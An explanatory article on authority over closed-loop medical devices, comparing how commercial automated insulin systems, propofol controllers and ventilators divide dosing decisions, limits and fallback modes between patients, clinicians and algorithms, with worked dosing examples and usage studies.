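# Who controls the dose: patient and clinician authority over automated insulin, anesthesia and ventilation

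## What is a closed loop, and which decisions can it take over?

A closed-loop medical device measures a patient, computes a change in treatment and delivers that change without waiting for a person's approval. Insulin pumps linked to glucose sensors work this way, as do some systems that infuse anesthetic during surgery and some ventilators in intensive care. Khodaei, Candelino and colleagues (2019), in *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems*, date the pioneering work to more than half a century ago and attribute the recent growth to better computers and better knowledge of physiology and drugs. Partly automated insulin delivery is now the standard of care for type 1 diabetes, according to Royston, Hovorka and Boughton (2025) in *Closed-loop therapy*.

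Every such device relies on people to choose its goal, cap its doses and step in when a sensor falls off. Designs differ greatly in how they divide this work between patient, clinician and algorithm, and the division directly affects safety because a wrong dose of insulin or anesthetic can kill.

### Sensor, controller, delivery device

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), divides a closed-loop device into a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator, which delivers the treatment. In an insulin system, the sensor sits under the skin and measures glucose in the fluid between cells, the algorithm runs on the pump or a phone, and the pump is the actuator. The loop is closed because each dose changes the patient's glucose, which the sensor measures and the algorithm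 uses to compute the next dose.

The sensor often measures a proxy for the quantity that matters. In newborns, for example, it may be impossible to measure oxygen in arterial blood continuously, so an automatic oxygen system has to rely on a light sensor on the skin. If the proxy diverges from the quantity it represents, the loop will hold the proxy steady instead of that quantity.

A device that only follows a program gets no feedback from the patient. A conventional pump set to one unit of insulin an hour delivers that amount whether glucose is 60 or 300 mg/dL. Target-controlled infusion, a common way to give anesthetic drugs, also runs without feedback from the patient. The clinician chooses a target drug concentration, and the pump uses a mathematical model of how the body distributes and clears the drug to calculate the infusion rate that should reach it. *First experiments of anesthesia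 control with optimized PID tuning* (Schiavo, Padula et al., 2020) describes a controller tuned on models of 13 patients in whom the concentration of propofol needed for half the maximum effect varied almost threefold. The same concentration in all 13 could leave one too deeply anesthetized and another close to waking, unless the anesthesiologist noticed and adjusted the target.

*The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* separates feedback loops that regulate the device from those that regulate the patient, and only the second kind counts here. A ventilator that holds oxygen at the 40% a clinician set is regulating itself. If it raises the oxygen because the patient's blood saturation has dropped, it is regulating the patient and has taken over a decision from the clinician.

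The term "open loop" can mislead. *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia* (Castañeda, Orozco-López and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any anesthetic in which the clinician makes the dosing decisions. But an anesthesiologist who adjusts the pump in response to a brain monitor is closing the loop by hand, though less often than a computer would.

### What the loops measure and deliver

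In type 1 diabetes the body makes no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so the patient must supply all of it. Basal insulin is the continuous background supply. A bolus is a single larger dose, given for a meal or a high reading. Insulin on board is insulin already delivered that is still acting, and leaving it out of a dose calculation can make the new dose too large. Clinicians judge the results by time in range, the share of time sensor glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L), and by HbA1c, a blood measure that reflects average glucose over about the previous three months.

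Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems combine a sensor, an algorithm and a pump. The approved systems that Royston and colleagues reviewed are all hybrid closed loops, which adjust delivery automatically but rely on the user to announce meals. A fully closed loop would not require meal announcements. In manual mode, the algorithm makes no adjustments and the pump delivers what a person has programmed.

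The main drug in anesthesia is propofol, which makes the patient unconscious and is usually given with an opioid such as remifentanil for pain. The bispectral index (BIS) is a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor computes from brain waves. A fully awake patient scores near 100, and 0 means the brain has no detectable electrical activity. The usual range for general anesthesia is 40 to 60.

A ventilator has more settings, mainly tidal volume (the size of each breath), the number of breaths a minute, the pressure that pushes air in, the fraction of oxygen in the gas, and positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), which keeps the lungs from collapsing between breaths. The usual feedback is blood oxygen saturation and the carbon dioxide in exhaled air. Trials often report ventilator-free days, the number of the first 28 days that a patient spends alive and off the ventilator. Patients who die are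 counted as having zero ventilator-free days.

### The proportional-integral-derivative rule

Many controllers in both diabetes and anesthesia use a rule borrowed from industry, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here u is the delivery rate and e is the error, the gap between measurement and target. For propofol, defining e as measured BIS minus target is convenient because a positive error then means the patient needs more drug. Some papers subtract the other way, which flips the signs. The integral ∫e dt is the error added up over time, and de/dt is how fast the error is changing. Kp, Ki and Kd are the gains, fixed numbers that set how strongly each term affects the delivery rate.

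Suppose a 70 kg patient has a BIS target of 50 and has been steady at that value on 434 mg of propofol an hour. That is 6.2 mg/kg/h, the median maintenance rate among the 139 patients in *Clinical Performance of a Bispectral Index Controlled Closed-Loop Administration System* (Schiavo, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2024). While BIS stays on target, the proportional and derivative terms are zero, and the integral term alone holds the rate at 434. Then the surgeon makes an incision, and BIS rises evenly to 62 over two minutes. A minute later it is down to 56. The gains in this example are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not for use on patients: Kp = 10 mg/h per BIS point, Ki = 2 mg/h per point-minute, Kd = 5 mg/h per point-per-minute.

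| Term | BIS 62, rising 6 points a minute | BIS 56, falling 6 points a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10 × 12 = +120 | 10 × 6 = +60 |
| Integral | 434 + 2 × 12 = 458 | 434 + 2 × 21 = 476 |
| Derivative | 5 × 6 = +30 | 5 × (−6) = −30 |
| Propofol rate | 608 mg/h | 506 mg/h |

In the second column, BIS is still above target, but the infusion rate has already dropped by 102 mg/h because the derivative term reduces it as BIS falls. The integral term is still growing and will continue to grow until BIS crosses 50. This helps if the patient now needs more drug than before, but it causes an overshoot if the surgical stimulus was brief.

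Real gains can be much higher. Schiavo, Padula and colleagues, in *Individualized PID Tuning for Maintenance of General Anesthesia with Propofol*, simulated a controller with a Kp of 0.2013 mg per second per BIS point. On a 12-point error, its proportional term alone is 2.4 mg per second, about twenty times the steady rate in the example, for as long as the error lasts. When a simulated stimulus raised BIS by 10 points, the controller brought it back to within 5 points of target in an average of 14 seconds across 13 virtual patients. In a wider set of 500, however, the lowest BIS was 39.2, just under the usual lower limit. Gains fitted to each patient's age, weight, height and sex kept the lowest value at 45.6, but BIS returned to target more slowly.

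Overshoot matters more in a patient than in a factory because, as Castañeda and colleagues point out, a controller cannot remove a drug it has already given. If the formula produces a negative rate, the pump can only stop and wait. Engineers therefore also cap the integral term, which could otherwise keep growing while the pump is at its limit and keep the drug flowing after the need has passed.

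### Planning ahead

A PID controller can respond only after the measurement has moved, as *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* notes in discussing the fast rise of glucose after a meal. Tuning the gains cannot remove this weakness, and delay makes it worse. The pump delivers propofol into the blood, but the drug acts in the brain. *Advanced DOA Regulation with a Whale-Optimized Fractional Order Fuzzy PID Framework* (2025) models the lag as dCe/dt = ke0·(Cp − Ce), where Cp is the concentration in the blood, Ce the concentration in the brain and ke0 a rate constant. Because the brain concentration lags behind the blood concentration, the monitor may show little change for a while after a correct increase in dose.

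Model predictive control deals with delay by forecasting. At each step, the controller uses a model of how the patient responds to predict glucose or BIS under many possible series of future doses. It picks the series that keeps closest to target without breaking any limit, and delivers only the first dose. When the next measurement arrives, it discards the rest of the plan and computes a new one. Royston and colleagues describe an insulin system that forecasts glucose an hour ahead and updates the forecast every five minutes. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* gives two reasons researchers came to prefer this approach for insulin: the forecast offsets the delays of sensing and infusing under the skin, and the model is fairly easy to fit to an individual.

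Even so, a widely used insulin pump still runs a version of PID that corrects for insulin already given. A third family of controllers, fuzzy logic, turns the working rules of experienced clinicians into graded "if-then" statements.

### Six decisions

Who controls the dose depends very little on which equation the controller uses. The same PID controller could run with a target fixed at the factory, one the patient can change at will, or one that only a doctor can unlock. The answers to six questions are a better guide to who has control.

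1. Who sets the target? It need not be a single number. IEC (2020), the international body for electrical standards, allows a range or a whole clinical protocol. A patient, a clinician or the manufacturer may choose it, and in some designs the algorithm does.

2. Who sets the limits? These cap the rate, the total dose, or how fast the dose may change. FDA suggests that the total include whatever the body has not yet responded to, which for insulin means insulin on board. Limits can matter more than the target: under a low enough ceiling the controller will never reach an ambitious target, whoever picked it.

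3. Who supplies the information that the sensor lacks? A glucose sensor cannot register a meal that is still on the plate, so the user of a hybrid system enters it, and Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026), in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, observe that people often misjudge the carbohydrate or leave the entry out. In the 2020 experiments by Schiavo and colleagues the anesthesiologist watched for movement, blood loss, grimacing and opening eyes. The controller worked from BIS alone.

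4. Who may add or refuse a dose? An override is a user's deliberate change to, or refusal of, what the algorithm proposes or does. Permission to add a bolus does not imply permission to block one. Sometimes a whole drug stays in human hands. Remifentanil often does, because anesthesiologists have no reliable measure of pain relief to feed into a loop.

5. Who may switch automation off? The person in charge may be free to leave automatic mode at any time, and the device may also leave it unprompted. Either way the display has to make the current mode plain, or the user may count on an algorithm that is no longer running.

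6. Who takes over when it fails? The state a device drops into after detecting a fault is its fallback mode. If a sensor disconnects, a drug pump might continue at a preset rate and sound an alarm. FDA advises designers to consider how quickly the user can react and what training a safe response takes. It also warns of a less obvious trap. By holding a vital sign steady, a loop can keep the usual alarms silent while the patient gets worse, so the person who takes over may be starting late.

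### Why time scale matters

Good answers to these questions depend on how fast the drug works and who is nearby. Insulin delivered under the skin goes on acting for hours. AID algorithms adjust it every 5 to 10 minutes, so a controller can make many more decisions before the first has taken full effect. If it has given too much, stopping the pump will not help quickly, and the user has to eat sugar. Users are usually alone, often asleep, and untrained in medicine. Some are small children, who may be unable to recognize or describe the symptoms of low glucose. An insulin pump's fallback therefore has to be safe even if nobody responds for some time, and firm dose limits make sense even though they make high readings somewhat harder to control.

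Propofol works in minutes. In the 139-patient study by Schiavo and colleagues, the median time from the start of the infusion until BIS fell below 60 and stayed there was 1.7 minutes. An error therefore shows up quickly, and its effect fades fairly quickly once the infusion stops. A specialist is also in the room, with other drugs and a breathing circuit available, so it is reasonable for the system to sound an alarm and give control back. That would be a poor plan for a patient in a bedroom at three in the morning. Intensive care falls between the two, because a ventilator acts breath by breath and trained staff are close, but a nurse may have other patients.

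Automation may change who is nearby. Castañeda and colleagues write that one benefit of closed-loop anesthesia is that one anesthetist could supervise several operations at once from a control room. This would save skilled labor, but it would also remove from the operating room the person the fallback plan depends on. An anesthesia controller in that setting would need limits and fallback modes closer to those of an insulin pump.

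## How much say does each insulin system leave its user?

A person choosing an automated insulin system in 2026 can buy one with adjustable basal rates, ratios, limits and targets, or one with a single setting. Medtronic makes the MiniMed 780G, Sequel makes twiist, and Beta Bionics makes the iLet. Insulet makes the Omnipod 5, whose tubeless pump (the Pod) sticks to the skin. Tandem's two pumps, the t:slim X2 and the Mobi, both run the Control-IQ algorithm, whose current version is Control-IQ+. CamAPS FX is an Android app that controls another company's pump.

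A July 2026 chart from ADCES, the American diabetes educators' association, compares all of these systems except CamAPS FX. It matches the makers' own documents with two small exceptions. It gives the number of Omnipod 5 targets as five but lists six, and it restricts twiist to iPhones, although twiist's *Resources* page listed two Android phones by August. Cambridge University Hospitals (CUH) explains the CamAPS FX controls in a patient leaflet, *Hybrid Closed Loop (HCL) system*.

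The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor is how far one unit lowers glucose. Active insulin time is how long the pump counts a bolus as still working.

| System | Target | Automatic correction boluses | Settings that shape automatic dosing | Can the user change a suggested bolus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL | Yes, up to every 5 minutes; the user can turn them off | Target, active insulin time | No |
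| Omnipod 5 | 100 to 150 mg/dL, in steps of 10 | No | Target | Yes |
| Control-IQ | Fixed range of 112.5 to 160 mg/dL, plus sleep and exercise modes | Yes, up to once an hour | Basal rates, correction factor | Yes |
| twiist | Any range within 87 to 180 mg/dL | No | Basal rates, correction factor, maximum basal rate, target range | Yes |
| iLet | "Lower", "Usual" or "Higher" (110, 120 or 130 mg/dL) | Yes, up to every 5 minutes | Target | It suggests none; it delivers |
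| CamAPS FX | About 80 to 200 mg/dL | No; the app suggests and the user delivers | Target, temporary "Boost" and "Ease-off" modes | Yes, at least to give part of it |

All six systems rely on the user to announce meals. All but the iLet take these announcements in grams of carbohydrate and have a manual mode that the user can choose. CUH's *Medtronic 780G Hybrid Closed Loop (HCL) system* leaflet recommends manual mode during steroid treatment, after unusually heavy drinking, and in illness when ketones (acids that build up when the body is short of insulin) rise above 1 mmol/L. When ketones are that high during illness, the automation cannot raise insulin fast enough.

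### Which settings still do something

Suppose a patient keeps having low readings at night, and a clinician cuts the programmed basal rate from 1.0 to 0.8 units an hour. On Control-IQ, this changes automatic delivery that same night, because the algorithm adjusts delivery up or down from the programmed rate. It does this every five minutes, using a forecast of glucose 30 minutes ahead. The same edit works on twiist, which also starts from the programmed rate. According to twiist's *Loop Algorithm* page, the system makes 72 predictions every five minutes, covering the next six hours.

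Editing the basal rate on the 780G has no effect while automation is on. An on-screen message tells anyone who opens the basal settings so, according to Medtronic's *MiniMed 780G system user guide*. The pump calculates basal insulin itself from the patient's total daily dose, which it updates at midnight, and adjusts delivery every five minutes. The Omnipod 5 also works from total daily insulin, but updates the figure at each Pod change and predicts glucose an hour ahead. According to an older Omnipod guide, the system uses the programmed rates only as a starting point, until it has 48 hours of history. The iLet has no basal rate to edit.

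A clinician trained on older pumps could therefore spend an appointment adjusting programmed rates that the 780G uses only when the automation stops and the pump falls back to manual mode.

Settings with similar names can also have different effects. MiniMed describes active insulin time on the 780G as a way to strengthen automatic corrections. At the recommended two hours, the pump treats previous doses as used up sooner and so corrects earlier. The Omnipod 5's "duration of insulin action" affects only the calculator that suggests boluses, not automated basal delivery. Control-IQ fixes the duration at five hours, according to the June 2023 edition of the educators' chart hosted by Stony Brook Medicine (2023).

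Control-IQ users cannot choose a target number at all. They can switch to a sleep mode, which narrows the range to 112.5 to 120 mg/dL and turns off automatic boluses, or to an exercise mode, which raises it to 140 to 160. But they can change how hard the algorithm pushes. When Control-IQ predicts glucose above 180, it calculates the bolus that would bring the patient to 110 and delivers 60% of it. Take a predicted glucose of 250, a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit and no insulin on board:

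full correction = (250 − 110) ÷ 50 = 2.8 units

automatic bolus = 0.6 × 2.8 ≈ 1.7 units

With a correction factor of 40, these become 3.5 and 2.1 units. Tandem Diabetes Care's *How to Make Control IQ Adjustments* (2026) advises clinicians in doubt to change the correction factor first, because it affects both basal adjustments and boluses. *Rethinking Control-IQ technology* (2026) likewise recommends strong correction factors. Used this way, the correction factor controls how aggressive the algorithm is, rather than estimating how the patient responds to insulin. A stronger factor also enlarges the boluses the pump suggests to the user.

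Tandem has kept more of the old controls than most of its competitors. CUH tells patients they can store up to six profiles of basal rates, ratios and correction factors, which suits people whose needs change with the menstrual cycle or shift work. Close Concerns' *Tandem announces US launch of Control-IQ+* reports that the upgrade also lets users set temporary basal rates while automation is running. Insulet has also given users more choice by adding the 100 mg/dL target, which was missing from the 2023 chart.

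The systems also differ in who sets the limits on insulin delivery. On twiist, the user sets the highest basal rate the algorithm may reach, and ADCES recommends setting it at five times the highest programmed rate. Insulet fixed that ceiling on the Omnipod 5 at four times the adaptive rate, though users choose their own maximum bolus, up to 30 units. The 780G's maximum basal and maximum bolus settings apply only in manual mode.

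### The iLet

To start an iLet, the user enters a body weight. No one, not even a doctor, can enter a basal rate, carbohydrate ratio or correction factor. Beta Bionics' guide for clinicians, *iLet Bionic Pancreas System* (2024), describes three algorithms that run side by side. A basal algorithm sets a dose every five minutes from the current glucose reading, the trend and the previous 24 hours of glucose. A correction algorithm adds boluses when glucose is well above target or rising fast, using model predictive control and accounting for insulin on board. A meal algorithm responds when the user announces food.

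To announce a meal, the user picks breakfast, lunch or dinner, and then "Usual for me", "More" or "Less". The user doesn't have to count grams of carbohydrate, but does have to judge how the amount compares with usual. The meal algorithm is meant to deliver 75% of the insulin the meal will need and leave the rest to the correction algorithm. If someone's usual breakfast takes 8 units in total, the "Usual" dose should settle near 6 units. "Less" would then be half that dose, or 3 units, and "More" would be one and a half times it, or 9 units.

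The iLet works out these doses by adding up the meal and correction insulin it delivered in the four hours after earlier announcements of the same meal. It discards a meal if the user announced another one during most of that window. It also discards the meal if glucose was more than 80 mg/dL above target at the start or the end, because a blocked or dislodged tube might have kept the insulin from reaching the body. Users enter fewer numbers than they would with the other systems, but these rules mean they need to eat more regularly at first. ADCES advises new users to space meals at least four hours apart in the first week and to eat mostly "usual" ones.

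Beta Bionics also sets all the limits. Basal and correction insulin together cannot exceed 3 units in any five-minute step while the sensor is working, and a meal dose cannot exceed 24 units. The basal rate cannot exceed 0.045 units an hour per kilogram, or 2.7 units an hour for a person of 60 kg. The insulin absorption model sets the peak in blood insulin at 65 minutes after a dose, the average for people with type 1 diabetes, and nobody can change this for a patient who absorbs insulin more slowly.

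The only setting left to the user is the glucose target, which can be different for part of the day. Moving from "Usual" to "Lower" reduces the target by 10 mg/dL but average glucose by only about 7. Routine training leaves out the target numbers because Beta Bionics considers them "not relevant to the user", since average glucose almost always ends up above the target. This is a weak reason for withholding them, because users need the numbers to know that the device cannot aim below 110 mg/dL.

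### Two more units at 250 mg/dL

Return to the patient with a glucose of 250, a correction factor of 50 and no insulin on board, who is not about to eat. A calculator aiming for 110 suggests 2.8 units. The patient thinks this is too little and wants 4.8. (The products would not all suggest exactly 2.8 units, but the user's request is the same: two more than the suggestion.)

If the correction factor is right, adding two units to the suggested dose is a dangerous mistake. The suggested 2.8 units would bring glucose to 110 mg/dL, and two more would push it toward 10, low enough to cause a coma, unless the pump cut basal insulin in time or the patient ate something. But if an infection has halved the effect of insulin, 2.8 units would leave glucose at 180, while 4.8 would bring it to 130. No pump has a sensor for infections, but the patient may know they have one.

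To change the suggested dose to 4.8 on the Omnipod 5, the patient taps the total, types the new number and confirms. The Omnipod guide says users have "the ultimate control" over the amount, up to the maximum bolus they have set. Control-IQ and twiist also let the user change the suggestion. ADCES advises against doing so on all three systems, with possible exceptions, because the calculator has already subtracted the extra insulin that the automation delivered in the background.

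CamAPS FX users deliver corrections themselves. CUH suggests giving about half the calculated dose when a meal bolus is late, so users can evidently change the amount, though the leaflet has no instructions for raising it. For a persistent high reading, CUH directs patients to Boost, which increases automatic delivery for a set time.

While automation is on, the 780G will not accept 4.8 units, and the patient can only take the suggested dose or decline it. A fingerstick reading higher than the sensor's would increase the suggested dose, and the pump may add corrections every five minutes once basal delivery has reached its maximum. To give exactly 4.8 units, the patient has to turn automation off and program the bolus in manual mode. Entering carbohydrate the patient won't eat would also increase the insulin delivered, but MiniMed and ADCES both warn against this.

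With an iLet, the patient cannot give any correction dose on their own judgment. Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System User Guide* tells users with high glucose to check that the sensor, tubing and insulin supply are working, to change the infusion set if they doubt it, and then to wait. It forbids using a meal announcement as a correction, and it forbids insulin from a syringe or another pump unless a clinician directs it. The algorithm could deliver the two units within five minutes if its calculations called for them.

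Users may want extra insulin partly because some systems are slow to correct by themselves. An Omnipod 5 with an adaptive basal rate of 1 unit an hour can deliver up to 4 units an hour, so it would need at least 56 minutes to supply 2.8 units beyond the usual background. A twiist with the same background rate and a limit of 5 units an hour would need at least 42 minutes. Both would usually take longer, because an algorithm seldom delivers the maximum rate for that long. On these two systems, the only quick correction is a bolus from the user.

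The systems also differ in what users can do when they want less insulin. Omnipod 5 users can reduce a suggested bolus as freely as they can raise it. A 780G user who finds the dose too large can decline it or stop it partway through, and can switch off automatic corrections. An iLet user who distrusts a correction can only pause all insulin, including basal.

### Open-source systems

Some people with diabetes run software that other patients and parents wrote. LoopDocs' *What is Loop?* describes Loop as a do-it-yourself app that community volunteers develop. Alternatives include Trio, iAPS and AndroidAPS, and the Trio documentation has separate instructions for users switching from each of the others. Users who choose between these apps are choosing the dosing rules. Because the code is open, a user with the skill can also rewrite those rules.

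Even without programming, a Loop user makes decisions that manufacturers usually make. The app can run as a closed loop, or it can recommend each change in basal rate and wait for approval. The user sets a correction range and a "glucose safety limit", the level that forecast glucose should not fall below when Loop recommends a bolus. According to LoopDocs, the user also chooses a "dosing strategy", which determines whether the app raises the basal rate or delivers boluses automatically when it calculates that more insulin is needed. LoopDocs also shows users how to tap a recommended bolus and type a different amount.

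Some of this control has reached a commercial product. Tidepool, a nonprofit, turned Loop into an app that FDA cleared in January 2023, and twiist runs a version of it. Tidepool removed do-it-yourself Loop's option to give correction boluses automatically. DiMe's *Tidepool's Regulatory Journey* quotes the approved use, under which the app delivers correction boluses only "with the user's confirmation". So a twiist user has more say over each correction bolus than someone running Loop on automatic boluses, but less say over the rules the system follows.

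Tidepool also changed how much of the recommended bolus Loop fills in on the Apple Watch, from 75% in the do-it-yourself version to 100%, to match the phone. A user in a hurry accepts the number on the screen, so the developer's choice of default determines many doses.

Medical Device Network reports that Sequel plans to offer a second algorithm, Diabeloop's DBLG2, on its twiist pump. If it does, users will be able to choose between algorithms without building their own system.

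### Should the user have these controls?

The case for taking manual corrections away starts with a common error called stacking, in which a patient gives a second correction before the first has finished working. Slides for clinicians hosted by Texas Children's list eliminating this error among the iLet's advantages. Automation makes stacking easier, because someone who sees 250 on the screen may not realize that the pump has been running extra basal insulin for the past hour. CUH warns patients that suggested corrections will often look smaller than they expect because of this extra insulin. Patients who keep correcting in the way that worked on older pumps can therefore overdose.

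Designers also have a reason to limit the user's control, because insulin the device has no record of can distort its learning. The iLet sizes each breakfast dose from the insulin it delivered after earlier breakfasts. If the user injects 2 units that the device doesn't record, glucose falls, the device delivers less correction insulin, and it will tend to underestimate how much insulin breakfast needs. The next breakfast dose is then too small, which tempts the user to inject again.

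Many people do not want the controls. Counting carbohydrates and timing corrections is daily, lifelong work, and a patient who does it badly or has given up on it loses little when a manufacturer removes the option. Dexcom, whose sensor the iLet uses, advertises the device on its *Connect with iLet Bionic Pancreas* page as one that "makes the decisions for you", which for some buyers is the main attraction.

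People who want to keep the controls usually begin by pointing out that the algorithm lacks some of the information users have. For example, a parent might give insulin for a whole sandwich, only for the child to eat half. Tidepool told T1D Exchange in an interview that this is why its app lets users edit a meal afterward. Editing can't remove insulin already in the body, but it takes the uneaten carbohydrate out of the glucose forecast, so the algorithm cuts delivery sooner. Tidepool also shows the predicted glucose curve on the home screen, so users can see the forecast before deciding whether to disagree with it.

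This is a claim to control over information, and the argument about stacking does not apply to it. A user who deletes the uneaten half of a sandwich from the meal record makes the automated doses more accurate. So does a user who reports that a meal will digest slowly, which twiist users do by choosing a picture of a pizza.

Control over the glucose target is also separate from control over the dose. A patient can be bad at calculating a correction and still have good reasons for wanting a lower average. T1D Exchange (2026) distributed the case of a 43-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes who was considering pregnancy, when clinicians aim for tighter glucose levels. She had already used an Omnipod 5 and a Tandem Mobi. Her new team recommended twiist, with a correction range of 87 to 97 mg/dL. Of the other systems compared here, only CamAPS FX can aim that low. An iLet would have protected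 her from stacking correction doses, but its lowest target is 110 mg/dL, and neither she nor her doctors could have set it lower.

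## When does an insulin system stop automating, and what must the user do?

When a glucose sensor expires, fails or loses contact with the pump, the user may have to take over, sometimes in the middle of the night. Some pumps visibly switch to manual mode. Others stay in a nominally automatic mode but deliver insulin at a steady rate regardless of glucose, a change that users can more easily miss. Users of every system but the iLet can also turn automation off themselves.

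### When sensor readings stop

Suppose a sensor fails at 2 a.m. and the user sleeps until 7. ADCES lists what five of the systems do when readings stop. Medtronic's *Returning to SmartGuard feature* gives the time limit for the 780G, whose automatic mode is called SmartGuard.

| System | What the pump delivers | What the user must do | How automation resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | "Safe Basal", a steady rate from the algorithm; after four hours, the programmed rates | Enter a fingerstick reading before the time runs out | After an exit, the user enters a fingerstick reading |
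| Omnipod 5 | "Automated: Limited", a steady rate from the algorithm, with no time limit | Get the sensor working again | By itself, when readings return |
| Control-IQ | The programmed rates, after 20 minutes | Get the sensor working again | By itself, when readings return |
| twiist | The programmed rates, within 30 minutes | Get the sensor working again | By itself, when readings return |
| iLet | Automated doses based on fingerstick readings, for up to 72 hours; then no insulin | Enter readings when prompted, and restore the sensor within 72 hours | By itself, when the sensor reconnects |

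By 7 a.m. the 780G would probably be in manual mode, and its warnings would have been hard to sleep through. Medtronic's *MiniMed 780G System Technical Guide* lists the lost-sensor alert among those that can turn into a siren after ten minutes. The Omnipod 5 would still be in automated mode, and its app's home screen would have shown the word "Limited" since about 2:20. Control-IQ and twiist would have delivered insulin at programmed rates for most of the night. If the user's glucose had started to fall at 4 a.m., none of these four systems would have cut the insulin in response.

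How well a pump's fallback works depends partly on settings the user may not have looked at for years. Control-IQ and twiist also use the programmed basal rates during automation, so bad rates tend to cause trouble that someone notices. On the 780G, bad rates can go unnoticed until automation stops. Medtronic requires a saved basal pattern before SmartGuard will start, but the pattern can be badly out of date by the time it is needed. For example, a child might start on 10 units of basal insulin a day and two years later get 18 from the algorithm. If nobody has edited the pattern, leaving SmartGuard cuts the child's basal insulin by 44%, from 0.75 to 0.42 units an hour.

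Safe Basal postpones this problem for four hours, because the algorithm chooses the rate. On the Omnipod 5, the problem arises only if the user chooses manual mode. This is a good reason to leave a pump partly automated, provided the user notices the reduced automation. The causes can be mundane, and an earlier Omnipod guide mentions radio interference, a new sensor warming up, and a Pod and sensor out of each other's line of sight on the body.

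A user who misses the word "Limited" can also lose a safety check at the next meal. Omnipod's US guide explains that the bolus calculator subtracts insulin on board only if it has a current glucose value. In its example of a 50-gram meal, at one unit per 10 grams, the calculator suggests 5 units. The user still has half a unit working from an earlier correction, but the calculator leaves it out because it has no sensor value or fingerstick reading. If the user had entered a fingerstick reading exactly on target, the same formulas would have given 4.5 units. The difference grows with the size of the earlier correction.

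The iLet keeps the most automation after losing its sensor, but its eventual shutoff is also the most severe. In "BG-run" (blood glucose) mode, it continues to calculate basal, correction and meal doses as long as the user enters fingerstick readings. If the sensor isn't replaced within 72 hours, the pump stops delivering insulin entirely. A person with type 1 diabetes can't safely go without insulin for even a day, so ADCES calls a backup plan "vital".

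### When delivery stays at a limit

Automation can also stop while the sensor is sending readings normally, if the pump has delivered its maximum or minimum for a long time. If glucose is still high after a long period at the maximum, the user may need more insulin than the algorithm is allowed to give, the sensor may be reading too high, or the insulin may not be getting into the body. A long period at the minimum is also ambiguous, because the sensor may be reading too low.

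After a long period at either minimum or maximum insulin delivery, the 780G goes into Safe Basal, and the user has to enter a fingerstick reading to keep automation from timing out. After a long suspension of insulin, the Omnipod 5 sounds an alarm and stays in the Limited state until the user clears the alarm. After a long period at maximum delivery, it prompts the user to check the sensor and look for the cause of the high glucose, but it stays fully automated. For Control-IQ and twiist, ADCES lists only missing sensor data as a reason for leaving automation.

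When glucose is high, a pump that withdraws its extra insulin may leave a user with a true reading of 300 mg/dL worse off, while one that keeps delivering the maximum may overdose a user whose sensor is wrong. A fingerstick reading can tell these two cases apart, so the request for one is reasonable even though users dislike it.

### Turning automation off by choice

Sometimes the user should end automation before the device does. Omnipod tells users to always switch to manual mode if they think the sensor is inaccurate. Medtronic tells 780G users not to use SmartGuard for a time after injecting insulin with a syringe or pen, because the pump doesn't count that insulin and might deliver more on top of it. A clinician has to advise them how long to wait.

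In manual mode on the 780G, users have to check their glucose with a meter before a bolus, because Medtronic tells them not to use sensor values for boluses in this mode. The feature that suspends insulin before a predicted low also returns to the setting it had before SmartGuard started, so someone who had left it off will not have its protection.

Restarting automation can take hours. If the user suspends all insulin for four hours or longer, the 780G needs five hours to update its estimate of active insulin before SmartGuard can restart. A pump that has been off for more than two weeks needs 48 hours. A checklist on the screen shows which conditions are unmet.

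### The MiniMed 670G

The MiniMed 670G, the 780G's predecessor, was the first hybrid closed loop that FDA approved. It returned users to manual control so often that many gave up on it. According to Medtronic's *About Auto Mode*, users had to calibrate the sensor with fingerstick readings, and missing a calibration could take the pump out of Auto Mode, its automatic setting. Its Safe Basal period lasted only 90 minutes, so a user who slept through a request for a reading could easily wake up in manual mode.

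In *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*, Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues (2019) followed 105 children aged 7 to 13 for three months. The children left Auto Mode an average of 5.8 times a week, mostly because of prolonged high glucose, a failed sensor check or a missed calibration. The exits for high glucose were meant for safety, but a child whose glucose stayed high after a missed meal bolus could then lose the automatic adjustments too. People with the most high readings would have lost automation most often. This fits early findings in *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes*, where a higher starting HbA1c predicted less use of the algorithm.

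Despite the exits, the children spent a median of 80.6% of the time in Auto Mode. In the earlier pivotal trial, the main study behind the device's approval, the medians were 75.8% for adolescents and 88.0% for adults. But trial participants had unusual support. In the children's trial, families uploaded pump data every two weeks, staff saw or phoned them regularly, and an adult had to be with the child every night. Forlenza and colleagues think this required supervision helps explain why children used Auto Mode more than adolescents did.

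Use was lower in ordinary clinics, and it fell over time. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020) describes a study in which average time in Auto Mode fell from 65.5% in the first month to 51.2% at six months. By then 28 young people (30%) had stopped using it, which implies a group of just over 90. The article mistakenly reports that half the patients were still using Auto Mode, but the 51.2% is the average share of time spent in it. Sensor use also fell, from 80.2% at the start to 68.1%, so some of the drop in automation came from people wearing the sensor less.

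At Boston Children's Hospital, 16 of 83 patients aged 6 to 25 stopped within months. They mainly blamed the number of calibrations and the forced exits, according to the Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019). Those who continued spent between 10% and 90% of the time in Auto Mode. Gregory Goodwin, who co-led the study, said the device needed "a technically sophisticated patient or parent". Medicine Matters, reporting on Goodwin's findings, adds complaints about skin reactions, sensors that fell off or failed early, supply problems and frequent alarms, most of which better control software would not have fixed.

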